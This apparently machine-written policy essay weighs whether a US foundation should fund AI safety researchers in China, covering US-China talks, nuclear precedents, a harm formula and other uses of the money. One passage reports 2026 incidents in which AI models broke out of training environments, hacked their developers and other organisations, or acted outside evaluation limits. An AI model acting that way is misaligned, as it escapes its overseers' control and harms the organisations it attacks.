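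Later that week, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up the incident channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House writes "super intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI". Both announcements describe the dialogue as an exchange of views on risks and benefits, with another round due by November.

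Bessent then said he expected the two sides to use that round to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in control of the technology, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). However, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that two days before Trump and Xi met, it was still unclear who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

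The presidents met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in major military decisions. But Trump spoke against global AI regulation there, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). It is unclear whether the dialogue held a separate session in November.

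Research funding and exchanges of scientists do not seem to have been on the agenda. Neither the September announcements nor Bessent's account of the results in Shenzhen mentions them. The closest item is the comparison of testing methods. Officials and company staff could do this without funding any research, although a foundation might offer to pay for university scientists to take part.

The choice of negotiators may partly explain the omission. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, written after an earlier summit in May, cited reports that trade officials were now coordinating AI issues. It described the first US-Chinese AI dialogue as more of a diplomatic and scientific exchange, and predicted that the new talks would lean towards export controls and the governance of models. The September talks did not cover chips after all, but trade officials still have little reason to bring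 up academic research budgets.

Cooperation has not softened American chip policy either. The new limits on overseas data centres took effect on the day the presidents met. The Commerce Department issued them, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing them. Bessent's Treasury was running the AI talks while it helped tighten the controls.

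### Help as aid to a competitor

Many American politicians would object to the grant simply because it helps a Chinese institution. In September 2025, Republicans on the House of Representatives' committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported finding more than 1,400 recent papers in which Pentagon-funded researchers worked with Chinese partners. More than half involved institutions with links to China's defence research. The committee wanted much tighter limits on such collaboration.

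Supporters of this view can also point to the conduct of Chinese companies. Lim and Kok report that on 8 September 2026, three American government agencies accused six of them, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to extract the output of American models. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. Beijing called the accusation groundless. Bessent argues that an American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers are already using in cyberattacks.

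This evidence is a good reason not to fund universities that do defence research, but it is weaker against other grants. The companies are accused of copying commercial models, which they could do without a safety grant. The committee's count does not show that a published test for dishonest models would help the Chinese military. Budget substitution is a harder objection to answer, because even a harmless grant could cause it.

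The Republicans' losses in the November midterm elections may not make Congress much friendlier to the grant. Morrison Foerster notes predictions that Congress will intensely scrutinize how the administration keeps advanced chips from reaching China.

### Talks on procedures only

The administration's policy is closer to a second position, which accepts talks about testing and emergencies while the two countries continue to compete. After the May summit, the conservative Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) took a similar view of the wider relationship, predicting that future engagement would manage tensions, test commitments and limit risks without resolving the main conflicts. RAND, as described earlier, prefers discussing incident reporting to technical cooperation because less information can leak.

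Others support such talks as a first step. In the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, Dylan Welch argues that the two governments should build channels now because they will need them when the risks are harder to ignore. He cites incidents from the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI models broke out of their training environment and hacked OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Anthropic found that its models had compromised three other organisations. Moonshot's Kimi K3 also acted outside the intended limits of a safety evaluation, so both countries have incidents to report. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) similarly want Washington and Beijing to get into the habit of talking before an emergency.

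Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua told Lim and Kok that the two sides could use an alert system without first trusting each other, as long as they recognised that they share vulnerabilities. That is an advantage over a grant programme, which would require each side to believe the other's account of what the researchers were doing. But a channel helps only if somebody answers, and in 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, also doubts that the new system will do much to reduce competition between companies.

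The governments have not said publicly what counts as a serious incident, so a foundation could fund work on the common definition suggested earlier and have American and Chinese experts test it on the summer's cases. They could consider, for example, whether China should have told the United States about Kimi K3 if no outside system had been damaged.

### Joint research

Most supporters of joint research are scientists and policy researchers outside government. They include De Luca-Baratta, who proposed the joint institute described earlier, and the Chinese and Western scientists who called in Venice for global safety funds. Bucknall and colleagues are more selective and favour areas such as verification.

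Supporters' best historical evidence is the Cold War cooperation described earlier, on permissive action links and at IIASA. They can also point out that alignment researchers already publish most of their results. The Cold War examples support paying for carefully chosen, open projects, but they are weaker evidence for giving Chinese researchers access to unreleased American models.

None of the three groups has publicly made it a central part of its programme to pay Chinese engineers to leave capabilities work. Such a scheme should appeal to the first group in one respect, because every engineer who left DeepSeek would help the United States stay ahead. That would be the foundation director's best answer if Congress asked why she was sending money to Beijing, but Chinese officials would read it too. If she said instead that the research would benefit both countries equally, the members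 who oppose any help to a competitor would take that as a reason to stop the funding.

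## What the funding could achieve if no one leaves capabilities work

Net diversion is zero if the company in Beijing replaces the engineer so well that it loses nothing. It is also zero if the foundation gives up on hiring company staff and instead pays for two junior posts at each of China's 28 key safety groups. In the second case, the foundation spends about $1.7 million a year and gets 56 more people doing safety research in China.

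The funding could still be worth the money if no one leaves capabilities work. It might make Chinese models safer, which matters outside China because a model trained in Hangzhou can help a criminal attack a hospital in Ohio. It might also give China more experts whom officials listen to, build working relationships that a later agreement would need, and teach Americans more about Chinese systems.

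### Safer Chinese models

For a grant to make a Chinese model safer, a researcher has to find a method that works, a company has to use it, and the method has to keep working once millions of people use the model. Suppose the 56 researchers finish 40 projects a year, one in ten produces something better than what the companies already have, and companies adopt half of those. The foundation would then get two adopted improvements a year, at about $850,000 each. These numbers are invented, but the share that companies adopt is probably the main concern.

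Companies often don't bear the cost of the harm their models do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that they have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that firms that spend heavily on reducing risk may lose ground to faster rivals. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but evidence on how well these work in the long term is limited.

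People may also ignore a safe method that is available to them. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which pairs of participants raced to develop an AI system. The unsafe option was faster and paid better, but carried a private risk. Participants often chose it, even when that risk could reach 0.9. They were volunteers, many from South Africa and Poland, with no company's reputation to lose, so the exact rates are weak evidence about how Alibaba would behave. Still, the conclusion that falling behind drives unsafe development is a bad sign for a programme in China, where most companies are trying to catch up with American ones.

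Developers are more likely to adopt safety methods that their customers want. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models businesses that build products on another company's language model. Because these businesses bear some of the costs when the language model is unsafe, they prefer safer ones, and competition among them generally leads to more investment in safety. A method that stops a model from leaking a bank's customer records would fit this description. A test for whether a model behaves differently when it is being watched would not, unless banks started asking for it.

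Funded researchers could also make safe designs perform better, so that developers give up less by choosing them, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends. For example, a model that reasons in words people can read may be easier to monitor but slower than one that doesn't. If a funded team made the readable version nearly as fast, companies would have little reason to refuse it. However, this kind of research is also the most likely to improve capabilities, so a cautious funder might exclude the work that companies would be most willing to use.

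### Experts whom officials listen to

Lao Mein, who asked coworkers in China about AI risk, thinks the main reason to fund alignment work there is to influence elite opinion and policy, and that the research results matter less. Grants for technical research would give people a reason to learn about the subject. Those people would form a community, and its respected members would change the minds of the elite, leading to changes in policy. Lao Mein considered this urgent because opinion shifts slowly and earlier efforts to build a community in China had not been very successful.

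This would also help with adoption, since a regulator can require a test that no company would choose to run.

The best evidence for the argument is that Chinese officials listen to scientists such as Andrew Yao and Xue Lan. But both were eminent long before anyone proposed paying junior safety researchers, and there is no sign that foreign grants gave them their influence. Part of the change Lao Mein wanted has already happened. In 2023, a reader pointed out that some well-known Chinese figures had signed a public statement about the risk of human extinction from AI.

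New posts would add to this slowly. A student who takes one in 2027 might be advising a ministry by 2040, but many of the important decisions about AI will probably have been made by then. The posts could help sooner by giving senior people staff. If a ministry asked Xue whether a new model could help someone make a pathogen, he would need a team that could run the tests within a few weeks, and two more researchers would make a real difference.

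But foreign money could weaken the people it was meant to support. Imagine that a professor at Peking University advises the government to require safety tests before companies release new models. A company that dislikes the idea learns that a foundation in California pays half of her team. The company can then question whose interests she serves instead of arguing that the tests are useless. Her colleagues who never took foreign money might also come under suspicion. Russia's treatment of foreign-funded charities suggests how severe such suspicion can become, although China still has a legal route for such grants.

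A funder could reduce the danger by publishing the terms of its grants, funding research the university had already chosen, and letting a Chinese institution pay part of the cost. A fund that several governments, including China's, pay into would be even safer.

None of this would fully protect a professor who advises ministers. The foundation should probably not pay her at all, and should instead fund people whose opinions matter less to the government. That makes the grants less risky, but also less effective at influencing policy.

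### Permissive action links

In the best-known case of helping a rival with safety, the United States shared a nuclear safety device called the permissive action link with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. The earliest versions were little more than locks built into a weapon's control and firing systems, so that nobody could arm it without the right code.

The Americans were partly protecting themselves, because an unauthorised Soviet launch could have destroyed an American city or started a war. Bucknall and colleagues say sharing was possible because both countries clearly saw the benefit of preventing accidental escalation, and because the early devices were so simple that the Americans could explain them without revealing anything sensitive about their weapons.

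A third reason, according to RAND, is that the two countries had already dealt with each other on such matters. Circumstances also tended to favour sharing with China and Pakistan, but the lack of similar engagement impeded cooperation. RAND concludes that the United States should get to know Chinese AI experts now, in case it needs their help later.

Other nuclear work supports this. American and Soviet scientists worked together on ways to verify nuclear tests in the Joint Verification Experiment, which Bucknall and colleagues say helped advance arms control agreements. In the 1990s, American weapons laboratories ran exchanges with Russian and Chinese laboratories on subjects such as storing nuclear material safely. The scientists protected their secrets by agreeing on security rules beforehand and discussing general techniques instead of particular designs. The exchange with Russia lasted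 from 1994 to 2005, but the one with China ended in 1999, amid American accusations of Chinese nuclear espionage. Cooperation between scientists can collapse when relations between their governments do.

The case of the locks supports the modest claims that a country can gain from making its rival's weapons safer and that this is easier when the experts already know each other. The second claim rests on only three countries, which differed in other ways. For example, the Soviet Union had thousands of warheads, so the United States had much more to gain from Soviet locks than from Pakistani ones. The Americans also shared an idea without employing any Soviet scientists, so the case is a better precedent for publishing safety research than for paying researchers in China.

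AI differs from a warhead in two ways that weaken the comparison. A warhead's lock is a separate part, whereas *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* points out that safety is part of an AI system's performance, because nobody wants an unsafe agent. If a Chinese company learns how to stop its coding agent from deleting customers' files, the agent becomes a better product as well as a safer one. An agent's safety is also harder to test conclusively. Engineers can test a lock by entering the wrong code, but an agent that behaves well in 10,000 trials may still misbehave in the next one.

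It's also unclear how much the funding would add to existing contacts between researchers. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers work together on AI more than researchers from any other two countries, and that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers. RAND thinks regular meetings may be enough to build relationships, even if the participants share no new technical information. Meetings cost far less than 56 salaries. People probably learn more about each other from a shared project than from a conference, but the foundation would need only a few such projects rather than two posts at every group.

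Working relationships between researchers would also help prepare for an AI agreement that no one has written yet. The Washington summit in September ended without a formal agreement on AI, as Kelly and colleagues note. If the governments negotiate limits on large training runs, both sides will need people who know how to check compliance, and those people will find it easier to start if they have already worked together. If the governments never reach such an agreement, this benefit may be worth very little.

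### Better knowledge of Chinese systems

*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, who dealt with export controls at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010. Chu thinks Washington should keep talking to China about AI because talks show where China is going, how it is getting there, and what its successes and failures are.

Joint research might offer the same kind of view in more detail. If the Berkeley professor spent three years testing models with the team in Beijing, she would learn which faults the Chinese researchers worry about and which safety methods they trust. American officials could then base their policy on more than rumours about Chinese progress. This could even help the two countries slow down together. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which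 two competing firms find it harder to keep to a moderate pace when capabilities are hidden, presumably because neither can be sure what the other has.

But university teams would mostly test published models, which researchers in California can download and test themselves. The greatest uncertainty is about the companies' unreleased models, which a student at Fudan University is unlikely to have access to. The governments may also exchange some of this information without the foundation if they compare testing methods in their official dialogue.

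Chu also said that talks help Americans understand Chinese vulnerabilities and even how to exploit them. A Chinese security official who read that would want to know what the Berkeley professor was telling people at home. To protect the researchers in Beijing, the foundation should promise that both sides will get the same information and never advertise the grants to Congress as a source of intelligence.

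### Wider use of safer systems

Making a dangerous thing safer can lead people to use it more. RAND reports that American policymakers feared that if Pakistan had better control over launches, it would keep its nuclear weapons at a higher state of readiness, and that the overall risk would go up. RAND compares AI safety techniques to seatbelts and brakes, which could let Chinese organisations drive faster and more dangerously.

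The expected harm from an AI system depends on how much people use it as well as on how often it fails:

H = n × f × h

The expected harm from an AI system is the number of tasks it does, multiplied by the share on which it fails and the average harm per failure. Suppose a Chinese company's agent does a million tasks a year and fails on one in 10,000, and each of the 100 failures does one unit of harm. A funded team then finds a method that cuts the failure rate to one in 40,000. If customers respond by using the agent three times as much, there are 75 failures, and total harm falls from 100 units to 75. But suppose a tenth of the tasks are now work such as controlling power grids, where a failure does ten times as much harm. The average harm per failure rises to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 units, and total harm is 142.5 units, which is more than before the team found the method.

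RAND describes three ways the seatbelt effect could hurt the United States. China could become a stronger competitor, its forces could set off a crisis by relying on systems that are somewhat safer but still unreliable, or an accident in China could be large enough to spread across its border. RAND adds that even non-technical cooperation, such as sharing advice on risk management, could have this effect, so a funder can't entirely avoid it by staying away from technical research.

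Foreign grants for safety research would probably encourage AI companies to expand. In the economic model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, subsidies raise both safety and profits, whereas audits and fines increase spending on safety but make adopting language models less profitable, which might slow adoption. A foreign grant resembles a subsidy because the companies benefit from the research without paying for it.

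Safer AI could also encourage companies to develop new systems faster. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms share the risk of a disaster. They don't race if the risk is high enough, but they can keep racing forever if it is low. A safety method that reduced the risk enough could therefore start a race that the risk had prevented.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) uses a model in which developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. When safety requires giving up a lot of performance, subsidies that narrow the gap between competitors make them put less into safety, because each has more to gain from a small lead. A grant that accidentally helped Chinese companies catch up could therefore make American models less safe too.

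These results are theoretical, and nobody seems to have measured whether safety research has made any country use AI more recklessly. Supporters of the grants can also reasonably reply that the formula leaves out the benefits of more use. A hospital that trusts an AI system, for example, may save more patients than the system harms. Chinese companies are also expanding quickly for commercial reasons and won't wait for a foundation's research. If use would have tripled anyway, the grant lowered the failure rate without causing the increase.

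The two governments have also limited some of the most dangerous uses of AI. In November 2024, as Bucknall and colleagues note, they agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the presidents' understanding in Shenzhen covers major military decisions in general. It is unclear how either government would check the other's compliance.

The choice of research topic may offer more protection. If an engineer shows that a model behaves well in tests but badly in ordinary use, a power company has a reason not to buy it. A method that fixes half of the model's faults makes the company more likely to buy it with the other half remaining. A funder who takes this danger seriously should therefore prefer testing to repair, even though repair has the more obvious effect on safety.

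### Other uses of the same money

The foundation could instead spend its $1.7 million a year on safety research at home, on helping people everywhere use existing results, or on paying Chinese researchers to move abroad.

If a junior safety researcher in Berkeley costs $150,000 a year, including office space, the foundation could hire about 11 there instead of 56 in China. To produce the same amount of safety research, each would have to be five times as useful as a researcher in China, or two and a half times as useful if pay in China has doubled since the old salary guesses. Researchers in Berkeley might have better access to the most advanced models, and the foundation could visit them more easily. But they would add less to the field if it is already more crowded there, and they would do little to build a community in China.

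Free publication is the closest modern equivalent of sharing the design for the locks. Translation would cost very little, since language models can do most of it and Chinese researchers already read English papers. Translating Chinese reports into English may be more useful, because American researchers could learn from work they would never otherwise read. The foundation could spend most of the money on 11 engineers who turn published safety methods into free software that works with DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models, because a company is more likely to adopt a method it can install in a day.

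Encryption provides an encouraging precedent. In the late 1990s the American government asked cryptographers around the world to propose a new standard and to look for weaknesses in each other's designs. Two Belgians won, and their method now protects most of the world's financial transactions. People could trust it partly because many experts had publicly tried to break it. Free safety software could earn trust in China in the same way, although companies would still need a reason to use it.

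Paying researchers to move abroad would be the most expensive option per person. At $200,000 each, including moving costs, the foundation could bring about eight people to London or Berkeley. It could easily check what they worked on, and they might learn more there. But Chinese officials are unlikely to let senior company researchers go, so most of the eight would be recent graduates or people who already worked on safety. Moving them would shrink the Chinese community that Lao Mein wanted to build. It would also look like an ordinary attempt to poach talent, which could make joint projects harder to arrange.

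| Use of $1.7 million a year | Safety gained | Capability leaked | Permission needed | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 junior posts in China | Moderate; adds local experts and contacts | Low to moderate; nearby companies may hear of results early | Both governments, repeatedly | Hard |
| 11 researchers at home | Moderate; little effect inside China | Low to moderate; China learns what they publish | Almost none | Easy |
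| 11 engineers producing free software and translations | Moderate to high, if companies use it | Low to moderate, and open to everyone | Little for material that is already public | Easy to check the work, harder to check its use |
| Moving 8 researchers abroad | Low to moderate; weakens the field in China | Low at first; higher if they return to company jobs | Exit approval for some, and visas | Easy while they stay |

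The grades are rough judgements, but they favour free software if the main aim is to make Chinese models safer. It reaches the same companies as research done in Beijing, and no official has to approve it every year. Its main weakness, like that of the Chinese posts, is that it can't make a company care about safety. Software that made models better at their ordinary work would spread most easily, so the foundation would need to choose methods with little effect on capabilities.

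The posts in China are better for a funder who mainly wants local experts and working relations, which free software cannot provide, but such a funder does not need all 56. With $300,000 the foundation could pay for ten posts on joint projects, chosen with professors who already work with Americans. The remaining $1.4 million would pay for nine engineers at home, who could ask their colleagues in Beijing why a company had tried a tool and then abandoned it. If China later ended the programme, the foundation would lose the ten posts, but Chinese companies could keep using the software.
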